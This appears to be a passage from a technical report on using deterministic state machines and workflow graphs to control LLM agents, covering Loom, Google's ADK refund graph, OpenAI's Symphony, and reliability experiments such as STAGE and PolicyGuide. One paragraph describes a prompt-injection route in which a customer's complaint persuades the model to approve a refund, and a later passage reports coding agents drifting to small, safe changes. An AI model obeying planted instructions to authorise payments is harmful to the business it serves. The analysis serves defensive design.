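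If a model call fails and the machine has retries left, it moves from CallingLlm to Error and tells the caller to wait. After the wait, the caller reports RetryTimeoutFired, and the machine returns to CallingLlm and repeats the request. If no retries are left, the machine moves to WaitingForUserInput and tells the caller to display the error. The conversation stays in the state's data throughout, so the user can continue from there. A failed tool, by contrast, counts as a finished tool whose result is an error. The controller adds this result to the conversation, so the model can read it and try something else.

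The retry has a weakness because none of Loom's seven actions is a request to start a timer. When the machine enters Error, it returns WaitForInput, which it also returns for several routine events, so the caller has to inspect the state and start the timer itself. If the caller's programmer forgets this, the run stays in Error until somebody shuts it down.

### Why the controller repeats itself and the model does not

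According to the documentation, the same sequence of events always gives the same sequence of actions. This is because, from a fixed starting state *s*₀, the first event determines both the next state *s*₁ and the first action. Then *s*₁ and the second event determine *s*₂ and the second action, and so on.

This works only if `handle_event` depends on nothing except the state and the event. Loom's structure makes that easier because the state machine is in the program's lowest layer, which is not allowed to depend on the layers that contain the server, the model providers and the tools. The retry delay is also outside the machine, which is notified only that the time has passed. However, the layers would not stop a programmer from reading the clock inside the function. Stately explicitly forbids this in its library. Clock readings, random numbers and generated identifiers must enter the machine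 as event data, and the library reports an error if a replay diverges from the log.

The model's response is one of the events. Most services choose each piece of a response at random, using probabilities that the model computes, and small rounding differences between runs can alter a response even without random choice. If the model is asked to correct the same typing error twice, it may edit the file the first time and ask a question the second. The machine is still deterministic, because it takes different transitions only in response to different events. Tools also cause variation, since two tools that run at the same time may finish in either order. According to the documentation of *agent* (2026), a package for the Go programming language, a recorded session replays identically if the model responses and tool outputs are the same.

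Developers can investigate a failure by saving the events from the failed run and feeding them to the machine again. They can then see how the controller reached the failure without paying for model calls or running any tools. They can also change one event to see what the controller would have done instead. Only fresh runs with the model can measure how often it would repeat a bad request.

### Two gaps in Loom's documentation

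A programmer could add an event to Loom, forget to handle it, and get no error from the compiler. Loom's documentation says that Rust makes the programmer handle every combination of state and event, and that new states or events cause compiler errors until they are handled. Rust does reject a `match` expression, its construct for choosing between cases, if a case is missing. But the instructions for adding an event mention a catch-all branch, which logs a warning for any invalid transition and returns WaitForInput. Such a branch matches every pair of state and event that the code does not list, so the compiler accepts the code even if the programmer has overlooked some pairs. A new state might still cause an error elsewhere, for example in the function that returns each state's name, but that error would not show which events the new state should handle.

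The catch-all branch covers most pairs of state and event. Loom has seven states and ten events, counting the four kinds of model event separately, which makes 70 pairs. The table covers 15, seven of them by the rule that a shutdown request works in any state. Most of the other 55 are probably impossible or harmless, but the table also has no row for ToolProgress, an event that reports on a running tool. The documentation describes tools moving from pending to running to completed, so either the code handles ToolProgress and the table omits it, or the event goes to the catch-all branch.

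The catch-all branch still refuses and logs these pairs, but the compiler can no longer help find omissions. The caller can't easily find them either, because WaitForInput looks the same whether the machine accepted or rejected an event. Meerkat, another agent core in Rust, returns an error for a transition that its rules do not allow. A programmer could also leave out the catch-all and list each rejected pair, though that takes more work. In *Deterministic state machines for non-deterministic agents*, jedarden counts the discipline of avoiding catch-all branches among the drawbacks of a state machine. Another is having to list every outcome in advance, and jedarden spent most of the first month of a system called NEEDLE adding outcomes missed earlier.

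The other gap is in the exit from Error, a state that records whether a failure came from the model, a tool or other input and output. Loom's description of the state allows a retry in all three cases, but the transition table allows one only when the failure came from the model. An agent in Error because of a tool failure could then only shut down. This probably does no harm at present, since no row in the table leads to Error from a tool failure, but somebody could later add such a row and assume that the retry will work. Loom's documentation already shows a test that generates arbitrary states and checks that a shutdown succeeds from each. A similar test could generate errors of all three origins and check that the agent can resume work after each.

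### A refund process moved from a prompt into a graph

In 2026 Google released version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of libraries for building agents. The new version lets developers write a process as a graph, in which each node is a piece of code or a model call and the edges determine which nodes can follow. Google demonstrates it with a customer refund.

In the older design, the model receives five tools and a prompt with instructions to follow five steps strictly: look up the purchase history, check the refund policy, issue the refund if the customer is eligible, send an email and close the ticket. The model chooses every step. In the graph, ordinary code fetches the purchase history. A model then compares the complaint with the policy and returns "true" or "false". If the result is "true", code issues the refund, a model writes and sends a confirmation email, and code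 closes the ticket. Otherwise, code closes the ticket at once.

Google reports that the graph cut the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per run by 56%, from 5,152 to 2,265, and the time from 7.2 to 5.7 seconds. A saving is plausible, because the model no longer has to reread the whole prompt to choose steps that never vary. But these are the vendor's own figures, which Google calls illustrative, and they come from one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with simulated responses from the other services. They don't measure how often each version handled a refund correctly. Google writes that an agent might follow a standard process 95 times out of 100, but this is an illustration, not a test result. The prompt version is also meant to send an email in every case, whereas the graph sends none after a refusal, so any refusals in the test would have exaggerated the graph's savings.

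Google also presents the graph as a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions for the model in a message or document. It argues that even a manipulated model has no path to an unauthorised action. That is true of steps the graph has no edge to, but this graph has an edge from the eligibility check to the refund, and the model alone decides whether to take it. A customer whose complaint persuades the model to answer "true" will get the money. The code that reads the answer makes this worse because it looks for the word "true" anywhere in the text, so "It is not true that this customer is eligible" would also lead to a refund. The developer could accept only the exact word, calculate eligibility from the purchase date in code, or require a member of staff to approve the payment, as in the refund machine.

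Google warns that fixed graphs become cumbersome when a process has to retry steps, gather more data or branch into further tasks. For those cases, ADK 2.0 lets developers write the workflow with Python loops and conditions. Developers who choose this option lose the list of edges where a reviewer could see every possible route to a refund.

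## OpenAI's Symphony: one component owns the state of many coding agents

Loom and the support agent each handle one task at a time. A team that runs dozens of coding agents also has to decide which agent works on what and notice when one has crashed. OpenAI's engineers first did this by hand. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what.

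Symphony, which OpenAI released in April 2026, takes over this supervision. It watches a team's issue tracker, where people record work as tickets, and keeps a coding agent running on every open ticket, up to ten at a time by default. Engineers write the tickets and review the results. In the first version, a Codex session read the tracker and started other agents, which worked but was not very reliable. The published version is mainly a specification, a text file that other teams can have their own coding agents implement. OpenAI had Codex build it in Elixir, a language suited to running many processes at once, and then in five other languages to expose ambiguities in the text. OpenAI does not plan to maintain Symphony as a product, but other developers have adapted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* mentions a version for Claude Code and GitHub's tickets.

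The specification is written for Linear, a commercial issue tracker in which every ticket has a status. A team's settings list some statuses as active and others as terminal. Active statuses, by default Todo and In Progress, mean an agent should be working on the ticket. Terminal statuses, such as Done and Cancelled, mean the work is over. A status on neither list, such as Human Review, means the ticket is waiting for somebody else.

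### Five names for three situations

Symphony's central rule is that the orchestrator "is the only component that mutates scheduling state". The orchestrator is ordinary code without a language model. The scheduling state records which tickets have an agent and which are waiting for another attempt. A worker runs one agent session in the ticket's workspace, a directory reserved for that ticket. When the session ends, the worker reports the outcome to the orchestrator, which updates the scheduling state. The refund machine had the same rule for one refund, and Symphony applies it to many tickets at once.

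The specification names five claim states, which are separate from the statuses in Linear:

| Claim state | Situation |
|---|---|
| Unclaimed | no worker is running and no retry is scheduled |
| Claimed | the orchestrator has reserved the ticket |
| Running | a worker exists |
| RetryQueued | no worker is running, but a timer will trigger another attempt |
| Released | the orchestrator has removed its claim, for example because somebody closed the ticket |

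A ticket can be in two of these states at once. Every claimed ticket is either running or waiting for a retry, so Claimed is an outer state that contains Running and RetryQueued, just as OPEN contained three states of the refund machine. A released ticket also meets the definition of Unclaimed, and if somebody reopens it, the orchestrator can pick it up again. The three distinct situations are therefore free, running and waiting for a retry.

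The orchestrator keeps a set of claimed tickets, a map of running ones and a map of scheduled retries. A ticket's state follows from which of these collections it appears in, so the orchestrator doesn't store any of the five state names. Like the refund agent's four flags, the collections allow invalid combinations, such as a ticket that is running and also has a retry scheduled. Having a single component own them makes such errors less likely, because all the code that updates the collections is in one place.

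### What changes a ticket's claim state

Seven kinds of event reach the orchestrator:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| a poll, every 30 seconds by default | compare running tickets with Linear, then start agents on eligible tickets |
| a worker exits normally | remove the running entry and check the ticket again after one second |
| a worker exits with an error | remove the running entry and schedule a retry after a longer delay |
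| an agent reports activity | update the time of last activity and the token counts |
| a retry timer fires | start a worker, or release the claim if the ticket no longer qualifies |
| Linear shows that a running ticket is no longer active | stop the worker |
| an agent has shown no activity for five minutes | kill the worker and schedule a retry |

This list is organised by event, whereas the refund table had a row for each pair of state and event, so implementers have to work out some pairs themselves. For example, after the orchestrator has killed an inactive worker and the ticket is in RetryQueued, the orchestrator may receive a report that the worker exited with an error. The specification has the orchestrator cancel any existing timer before it creates a new one, so the late report may lengthen the wait but can't leave two timers running.

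Work on a ticket ends only when its status changes, so it can continue after a session exits normally. Within one session, the worker lets the agent take up to 20 turns and checks the ticket's status after each. If the ticket is still active when the session ends, the orchestrator starts another session about a second later. An agent that completes the code but doesn't update the ticket will therefore receive the same ticket again. The settings include no limit on the number of sessions per ticket.

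### Checks before a launch

The orchestrator starts an agent on a ticket only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The ticket has an internal ID, a readable identifier, a title and a status.
2. Its status is active and not terminal.
3. It is neither running nor claimed.
4. Fewer than the maximum number of agents are running, both overall and for tickets with this status.
5. If its status is Todo, every ticket that blocks it has reached a terminal status.

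The last condition lets a team set the order of work without writing a workflow. Kotliarskyi and colleagues marked an upgrade of React, a library for user interfaces, as blocked by a migration to the build tool Vite, and agents began the upgrade only after the migration was complete. The condition doesn't apply to tickets in the In Progress state, so if somebody moves a blocked ticket there by hand, an agent can start on it.

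The third condition causes a problem for retries. A ticket in RetryQueued is already claimed, so a programmer who applied the list literally when the timer fires would never restart the ticket. The retry has to ignore its own claim, but readers of the specification must infer this. The detailed retry steps also don't cover a ticket that is still active when its timer fires but has acquired a new blocker. According to a shorter summary elsewhere in the specification, the orchestrator should release the claim. Both problems remained in the published specification after Codex had implemented it in six languages, though Codex may have resolved them sensibly each time.

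Once a ticket passes, the worker also checks that the agent will start in the ticket's own workspace and that this workspace is inside the folder set aside for workspaces. These checks cover only the starting directory, so the agent's commands may still reach other files. Symphony leaves sandboxing and approvals to each implementation, and one of its example policies approves every command and file change automatically.

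### How one owner prevents two agents on one ticket

Suppose that two schedulers share the work and both look at ticket ABC-123:

| Step | Scheduler A | Scheduler B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds ABC-123 free | |
| 2 | | finds ABC-123 free |
| 3 | claims it and starts an agent | |
| 4 | | claims it and starts an agent |

Each scheduler checked correctly, but B's information was out of date by the time it acted. Programmers call this a race condition. It may appear only once in thousands of runs, which makes it hard to find by testing.

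Symphony's orchestrator finishes handling each event before it reads the next. Suppose ABC-123 is waiting for a retry, and its timer fires at the same moment as a poll. If the orchestrator handles the timer first, it starts a worker and records ABC-123 as running, so the poll skips the ticket. If it handles the poll first, it skips ABC-123 because the ticket is already claimed, and the timer then starts the worker. Either order starts exactly one agent. A waiting ticket has to stay claimed so that a poll handled before the timer skips it.

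The same reasoning covers every sequence of events. The invariant, that no ticket has more than one worker, holds at the start because there are no workers. Only a launch can add a worker, and the orchestrator launches one only when the ticket has none, then records the launch before handling another event. No event can therefore take a ticket from one worker to two. This assumes that a worker has stopped when the orchestrator removes its entry. If an attempt to kill an inactive worker fails unnoticed, the retry will start a second agent on the same ticket.

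The argument also holds only for a single orchestrator. If a team mistakenly starts two copies of Symphony on the same project, neither has access to the other's claims, because each keeps its claims in its own memory and doesn't write them to Linear. An agent usually moves its ticket to In Progress, but that is also an active status, so the other copy would still start an agent on the same ticket.

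Cursor tried having the agents coordinate themselves. Agents of equal rank read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose their own work and updated the file, using a lock so that only one agent could write at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others wrote to the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the effective output of two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners from workers. The locking failures came from models that had to follow a protocol on every write, whereas in Symphony code follows the protocol and the agents never see it.

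Coordination causes trouble in many other projects. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) categorizes the problems that practitioners reported. Orchestration and execution was the largest category at 22.0%, including 62 reports about handing tasks between agents and 40 about steps running in the wrong order. Memory and state management came second at 14.7%. These are shares of reported problems, so they do not measure how often the systems fail.

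### Retry delays

After a failure, the delay in milliseconds before retry number *n* is

min(10000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, 300000).

The first retry comes after 10 seconds, and each later delay is twice as long until the limit of five minutes applies:

| Retry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in seconds | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Without the limit, the sixth delay would be 320 seconds and the tenth 5,120 seconds, or about 85 minutes. With this retry schedule, a short network fault delays work only briefly, a longer outage does not cause a large number of requests, and work resumes within about five minutes after the outage ends. If every agent slot is taken when a timer fires, the orchestrator puts the ticket back in the queue.

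The formula limits the delay, but the settings don't limit the number of retries. An agent that fails immediately every time, perhaps because a setup script is broken, would start up to 12 times an hour indefinitely. A designer could add a guard on the attempt number and a FAILED state that only a person can clear. The failing ticket would also be easier to find, because it would no longer look like one that is about to recover.

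### Restarting without a stored state

The claims, timers and attempt numbers exist only in the orchestrator's memory. After a restart, Symphony rebuilds what it needs from Linear and the disk. It fetches all tickets with a terminal status from Linear and deletes their workspaces. Then it polls for active tickets and starts agents on the eligible ones. Symphony derives each workspace's name from the ticket's identifier, so a new agent works in the same directory as the ticket's previous agent and finds that agent's unfinished files.

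The restart loses some information, so a ticket that was waiting five minutes for its next attempt can start immediately. Symphony can pass the attempt number to the agent's prompt, which lets a team give different instructions for first runs and retries. After a restart this number is empty, so an agent may receive first-run instructions in a workspace with half-finished changes. If an old agent process has survived the crash, the new orchestrator has no record of it and may start a second agent in the same workspace.

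*STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) describes a system of agents that solves mathematical problems and stores much more than Symphony does. Its orchestrator, also ordinary code, saves the complete state of a problem to a file at every change and uses that file to make each decision.

Symphony does not need such a file because repeating work on a ticket usually wastes only time and tokens. If a refund controller lost its record of being in PAYING, it might send the money twice, and a list of open refunds would not show whether the first payment had gone through.

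### Ticket statuses that agents write themselves

Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe Linear as a state machine in which tickets move through statuses such as Todo, In Progress, Review and Merging. Symphony's orchestrator only reads these statuses. The coding agents usually write them, following a file called `WORKFLOW.md`, which Symphony sends them as a prompt. The specification has no table of which status may follow which, so the orchestrator has no rule for refusing an agent that moves a ticket from In Progress straight to Merging. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that Symphony "ensures agents follow" the documented workflow, but the specification relies on the prompt alone to keep statuses in order, as Replit did for its code freeze.

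An agent's status changes can also affect other agents. When a running ticket reaches a terminal status, the orchestrator stops its worker at the next poll and deletes the workspace. Symphony's optional tool for Linear lets an agent make arbitrary queries and changes with Symphony's credentials, although the agent never sees the access token. An agent that marked the wrong ticket as Done could therefore stop another agent and destroy any work the other agent had not saved elsewhere. An orchestrator could prevent this by making the status changes itself and accepting each agent's requests only for that agent's ticket and only for declared transitions.

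Agents may also create tickets, such as when they notice a performance problem outside their current task. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration*, a developer reviews these before Symphony assigns them. That may be how OpenAI's teams work, but the launch conditions don't require a review. The ticket record that the orchestrator reads has no author field, so if an agent files a ticket as Todo, the orchestrator will treat it like one filed by a person.

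### From prescribed steps to objectives

Kotliarskyi and colleagues built a state machine for scheduling, but concluded that "treating agents as rigid nodes in a state machine doesn't work well". Their early versions asked Codex only to implement a task. A workflow with a single implementation step didn't provide for other work Codex could do, such as splitting the task into several pull requests (sets of changes proposed for review) and reading and responding to reviewers' comments.

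The team gave Codex command-line access to GitHub and instructions for reading the logs of automated tests. They could then assign work that the original step did not cover, such as closing old pull requests or reporting how much work was completed and how much was abandoned. Eventually they gave agents "objectives instead of strict transitions", as a good manager gives an employee a goal.

They argue that a prescribed step reflects what its designer thought the model could do at the time. When a better model arrives, the step still confines it to the old task, and somebody has to redesign the workflow before the team benefits. This is persuasive for software development, where a new way of reaching the goal is often welcome, but less so for refunds, because the shop does not want a more capable model to find a new route to a payment.

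Once engineers assigned whole tickets to agents, they could no longer correct an agent while it worked, and some results were not at all what they wanted. The team responded with more automatic tests, better documentation and tools that let agents operate the application in a browser. Most of these additions check or improve the result without setting a fixed order of steps. Engineers still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgement.

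The only figure OpenAI gives for Symphony's effect is a 500% increase in merged pull requests on some of its teams in the first three weeks. It does not give the teams' starting numbers or compare them with similar teams that did not use Symphony. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* (2026) adds that Symphony works best in codebases already prepared for agents, as OpenAI's was, so other teams may see a smaller increase. Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work, since one ticket can produce several and Symphony encourages people to try speculative changes. Even a reliable figure for the whole system would not show whether giving agents objectives works better than prescribing their steps. A later section covers controlled experiments that have tested this.

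### The dispute over graphs

OpenAI had argued for flexible control a year earlier in *A practical guide to building agents*. Werner (2025) reported the guide's release in April 2025 in *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. In the guide, OpenAI recommends agents for tasks that have resisted ordinary automation because they need judgement, have unwieldy rules or depend on free text. In its example of payment fraud, a rules engine flags transactions that meet preset criteria, while a model can consider the context and notice a suspicious payment that breaks no rule. For other tasks, according to the guide, a deterministic solution may be enough.

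The guide criticises frameworks that make developers define every branch, loop and condition in a graph beforehand. It says that a graph is visually clear but becomes cumbersome as the workflow grows more dynamic, and often requires a specialised language. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison because it recommends its own Agents SDK, in which developers write the workflow in ordinary code.

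The objection combines two separate choices, which notation to use and who decides the next step. Ordinary code can set the order of steps as strictly as a graph can, as it did in the durable version of the support agent, where the approval came before the email. A graph can also contain a node in which a model works freely for an hour. If a graph is awkward to write, that is a reason to use code, but not a reason to let the model choose the steps.

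Google defends its graphs by citing cost and security, as in its refund example, but it also lets developers write less regular processes in code. Both companies would automate a fixed routine with fixed steps, so their advice differs less than their criticism of each other's designs suggests.

OpenAI's guide also keeps some control outside the model. The agent's loop can end after a maximum number of turns. Developers can also rate each tool's risk, for example by whether its effects are reversible, and have the software pause before a risky call. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) emphasizes the surrounding software even more, since it must manage context and coordinate subagents for agents to run for days.

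### Fixed scheduling, flexible work

Symphony can use declared transitions for scheduling and objectives for coding because scheduling depends much less on what a ticket contains. The correct response to a crashed worker is the same whether the agent was fixing a spelling mistake or moving a database. Symphony can look up whether a ticket already has an agent, and a more capable model couldn't improve on that. The steps needed to complete a ticket depend on its content, and often nobody knows them until the agent has read the code. In Harel's terms, Running is a state and the agent's work is an activity inside it. OpenAI's team stopped prescribing how the agent does this work but still controls when it starts and stops.

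Some designers also fix the stages of the work. *STAR-PólyaMath* takes every problem through setup, exploration, planning, step-by-step execution and a written solution, and moves on only after an explicit verdict. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes coding systems with similar stages, such as planning, coding and debugging. In *Symphonika* (2026), the developer Paulo Matos presents his own orchestrator, which follows each GitHub ticket through a defined workflow. Fixed stages make more sense when all tasks have a similar structure, as mathematical problems do, than when one ticket is for a new feature and the next is for a report.

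Ticket statuses fall between scheduling and coding. An agent that moves its ticket between In Progress and Review too early causes little harm. A move to Merging can put unreviewed code into the product, so it needs a check that does not depend on the prompt. OpenAI has such a check for security. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a podcast that an automatic scan examines every pull request at the company and blocks the merge if it finds a problem, according to a Chinese-language account by 龙, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. A team that also wants human review can set the code repository to refuse any merge without a person's approval, and still let the agent decide how to prepare the change.

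## Experiments in which an enforced workflow made service agents more reliable

To test whether an agent completes more tasks when code fixes the order of its steps, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the fixed order. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *StateFlow*. Later researchers studied the same question in customer service, where a company has a written procedure and wants its agents to follow it every time.

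### StateFlow against the ReAct loop

In ReAct, a common form of the agent loop, one long prompt tells the model to write a thought before each action. StateFlow replaces the loop with a state machine and gives the model a short instruction for the current state.

Wu and colleagues used six states for a test in which the agent answered questions by querying a database in SQL. In Init, the program always lists the database's tables. The model inspects a table in Observe, writes a query in Solve, and checks and submits the answer in Verify. Error handles failed commands, and End is the final state. The program usually picks the next state by matching text in the latest output, so an error message leads to Error and a successful query leads to Verify. Where text matching is too crude, a designer can have a model choose the next state.

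With GPT-3.5, the success rate on 1,034 questions rose from 50.7% with ReAct to 63.7% with StateFlow, and the cost fell from $17.70 to $3.82. With GPT-4, the success rate rose from 60.2% to 69.3%. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-3.5 improved from 55.5% to 83.3%. The cost fell mainly because the prompts were shorter. ReAct sent about 2,000 tokens of instructions and worked examples with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had 400.

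Some of the improvement came from the better procedure rather than from its enforcement. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow StateFlow's order of steps, GPT-3.5's score rose to 57.7%, a little over half of the total gain from StateFlow. GPT-4's score fell to 57.9%, although the state machine had improved both models' scores. Removing the Observe state lowered GPT-3.5's score by about six points, removing Error lowered it by about five, and removing Verify lowered it by less than two.

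*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea, using state machines with nested states, to programming, software design and answering questions about images. The state machines beat direct prompting in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model. The smaller general-purpose models improved in all six of their cases, and the larger ones improved in three of six.

Newer experiments use models several generations later than those in StateFlow, and these models call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing actions as text. A language model now drafts the graph from a company's policy, whereas Wu and colleagues designed each of StateFlow's machines by hand. The newer experiments also measure success in every one of several attempts, rather than an average over single attempts.

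### Simulated customers and Pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the test that most of this work uses. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change the company's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result for that task and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

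*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a Telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the simulated phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. Telecom tasks combine several faults, and the final check tests, for example, whether the phone is connected.

For repeated runs, Yao and colleagues defined Pass^k as the probability that an agent solves a task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

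C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs has a Pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, on that task. When *n* equals *k*, the task counts as 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

Running each task only once can hide large differences in predictability. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest averages 80% on single runs, and so does an agent with an 80% chance on every task. The first has a Pass^3 of 80%, while the second has 0.8³, or about 51%. A company using the first agent can find the tasks that fail and send them to a person, but it can't do this with the second, which may fail on any request. An agent with an average success rate of *p* has a Pass^k between *p*ᵏ and *p*, and the closer Pass^k is to *p*, the more the agent's failures fall on the same tasks.

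In 2024, GPT-4o solved over 60% of the shop tasks in a single run but fewer than 25% in all eight runs. The gap remains in much newer models. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the product tasks in *E-Bench* (2026) at least once in three runs and 58.8% in all three.

Pass^k is an imperfect measure of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench repeats tasks without disturbing them, so the score does not show what happens when a tool fails or a request changes. An agent can also reach the correct final database by an incorrect procedure, as in Yao and colleagues' example of an agent that returns an order without first asking the customer to confirm. The simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues found customer errors that made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of Telecom ones. These errors count against the agent, and under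 Pass^k a single such conversation fails the whole task.

### STAGE: one part of the policy at a time

Two experiments from August 2026 measured Pass^k with and without a workflow graph. Luo, Chen and colleagues, who wrote *STAGE* (2026), work at BMO Financial Group, a bank that is testing the system internally.

STAGE turns a written procedure into a graph before it handles any cases. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in these experiments, splits the text into individual rules, actions and branching conditions. It groups related rules into limited tasks and makes each task a node, with the tools it needs and a fixed format for its result. Software checks that the graph covers the procedure and has valid connections. People then review and approve the graph, which stays unchanged during the tests. The Telecom graph has 13 nodes and two decisions, while the largest, for disputed card payments,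 has 26 nodes and nine decisions.

At each node, the model receives the rules for that task, the facts saved by earlier nodes and the tools assigned to the node. If the refund procedure ran this way, the model would receive the identity rules and the lookup tool while checking a customer's identity, but nothing about payments. At every node, the model returns its findings and evidence in the required format. At a decision node, it must choose one of the declared outcomes.

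Code then checks the model's result, asks the model to try again if the result is invalid, saves the new facts and moves the case to a permitted next node. In the terms used for the refund machine, the nodes are states, the outcomes are events and the saved facts are the extended state. A mistaken judgement by the model can still send a case down a permitted but wrong branch, as in Google's refund graph.

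For the baseline, Luo and colleagues used the same model, agent software and evidence, but put the complete policy in one prompt and let the model choose every step. They ran each case three times. The table shows Pass^3 in percent, with the baseline before the arrow and STAGE after it.

| Workflow | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral Abuse | 88.0 → 95.5 | 79.0 → 88.5 | 73.0 → 89.0 | 84.5 → 94.5 |
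| Retail | 37.5 → 65.0 | 27.5 → 72.5 | 32.5 → 65.0 | 60.0 → 70.0 |
| Telecom | 32.5 → 92.5 | 25.0 → 72.5 | 27.5 → 57.5 | 27.5 → 80.0 |
| Smart Dispute | 54.0 → 96.0 | 24.0 → 90.0 | 24.0 → 70.0 | not tested |
| Paystub Fraud | 21.6 → 68.6 | 17.6 → 82.4 | 27.5 → 62.7 | not tested |

STAGE scored higher in all 18 comparisons. The gains were 30 to 60 points on Telecom and 7.5 to 16 on Referral Abuse, an investigation of suspected misuse of a referral scheme. Referral Abuse had less room for improvement because the baseline already scored at least 73%. The task's six steps also run in sequence without branching, so the baseline model had few decisions to make about what to do next.

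Single runs would have understated some of these gains. Nova's average on Telecom rose 11.7 points, from 60.8% to 72.5%, while its Pass^3 rose 30 points. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 96% on Smart Dispute in both average and Pass^3, so the same 48 of 50 cases succeeded in every run and the other two always failed.

The added cost depended heavily on the model. On Telecom, Luo and colleagues report that the average cost per case rose from 0.9 to 2.1 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 4.5 to 31.9 cents with Haiku, but hardly changed with Gemma. Across all five workflows, Haiku with STAGE cost 5.3 to 14 times as much as its baseline. The largest increase was on Referral Abuse, where Haiku gained 9.5 points. STAGE was cheaper in only two of the 18 comparisons. The model has to write out its findings and evidence at each node, and every rejected result requires another call. These figures exclude the work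 of building and maintaining the graphs, which Luo and colleagues did not measure.

They also tested two partial versions of STAGE with the same graphs. In the first, every node's prompt contained the whole policy, while code still controlled the transitions. In the second, the model saw only each node's own rules but could move to any node in the graph. Pass^3 in percent was:

| Workflow and model | Baseline | Whole policy at each node | Model chooses the next node | STAGE |
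|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Telecom, Haiku | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 72.5 |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Smart Dispute, Haiku | 24.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 90.0 |

The second version tests declared transitions most directly, and removing them lowered scores by 12 to 56 points. However, enforcing them was not enough for Haiku, which did no better than the baseline on Telecom and worse on Smart Dispute when it saw the whole policy at each node, even though code still fixed the order. Much of STAGE's benefit therefore comes from showing the model less text at a time, which a designer can do only after dividing the work into states. Luo and colleagues did not test a version in which the model chooses among the permitted next nodes, and giving it that limited choice may lower scores less than removing the declared transitions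 did.

Runs on Smart Dispute were also checked for completeness, meaning that the agent had carried out every required operation after its prerequisites. For the longest procedures, the baseline reached an acceptable outcome in 72 to 77% of runs, depending on the model, but no run was complete. With STAGE, 70 to 91% of runs were complete.

### PolicyGuide: the graph and the tracker

STAGE changes several things at once. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separated two parts of such a system, the policy compiled into a graph and the external component that tracks the agent's progress.

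PolicyGuide keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds a second model call, the verifier. Before the agent answers a customer's message, the verifier reads the conversation and the saved position of each open request in the graph. It moves each request forward until it reaches a node whose conditions the conversation does not satisfy. The agent then receives an instruction for that step, such as looking up the customer's booking before changing it. Code saves the new positions, so the verifier does not have to reconstruct them from the conversation.

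Kang and colleagues tested four versions with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. All scores are Pass^4.

| Domain | Plain loop | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier with the raw policy | Verifier with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Retail, 40 tasks | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom, 40 tasks | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.675 |

On the airline tasks, the agent solved one more task with the graph alone, three more with the verifier alone, and eight more with both. The two evidently depend on each other. With only a graph in the prompt, the agent must still keep track of its own position, and a verifier with only the raw policy has no fixed set of positions to save. The extra model calls can't be the whole explanation, because the version with the raw policy makes them too. Barres and colleagues had already found that a more detailed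 workflow in the prompt improved Telecom scores only slightly.

With 50 airline tasks, each score has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.14. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because the agents attempted the same tasks. Kang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.30 for PolicyGuide's gain of 0.16 over the plain loop, so the gain is probably real but may be very small. The 0.10 difference between the two verifiers is less certain. ToolGuard, a system that checks tool calls with fixed code, also scored 0.52, and the interval for PolicyGuide's lead over it runs from −0.04 to 0.26. The airline results alone are therefore not enough to establish that the graph improves the verifier. The telecom results are stronger evidence, since the graph raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 27 out of 40, which is unlikely to be chance.

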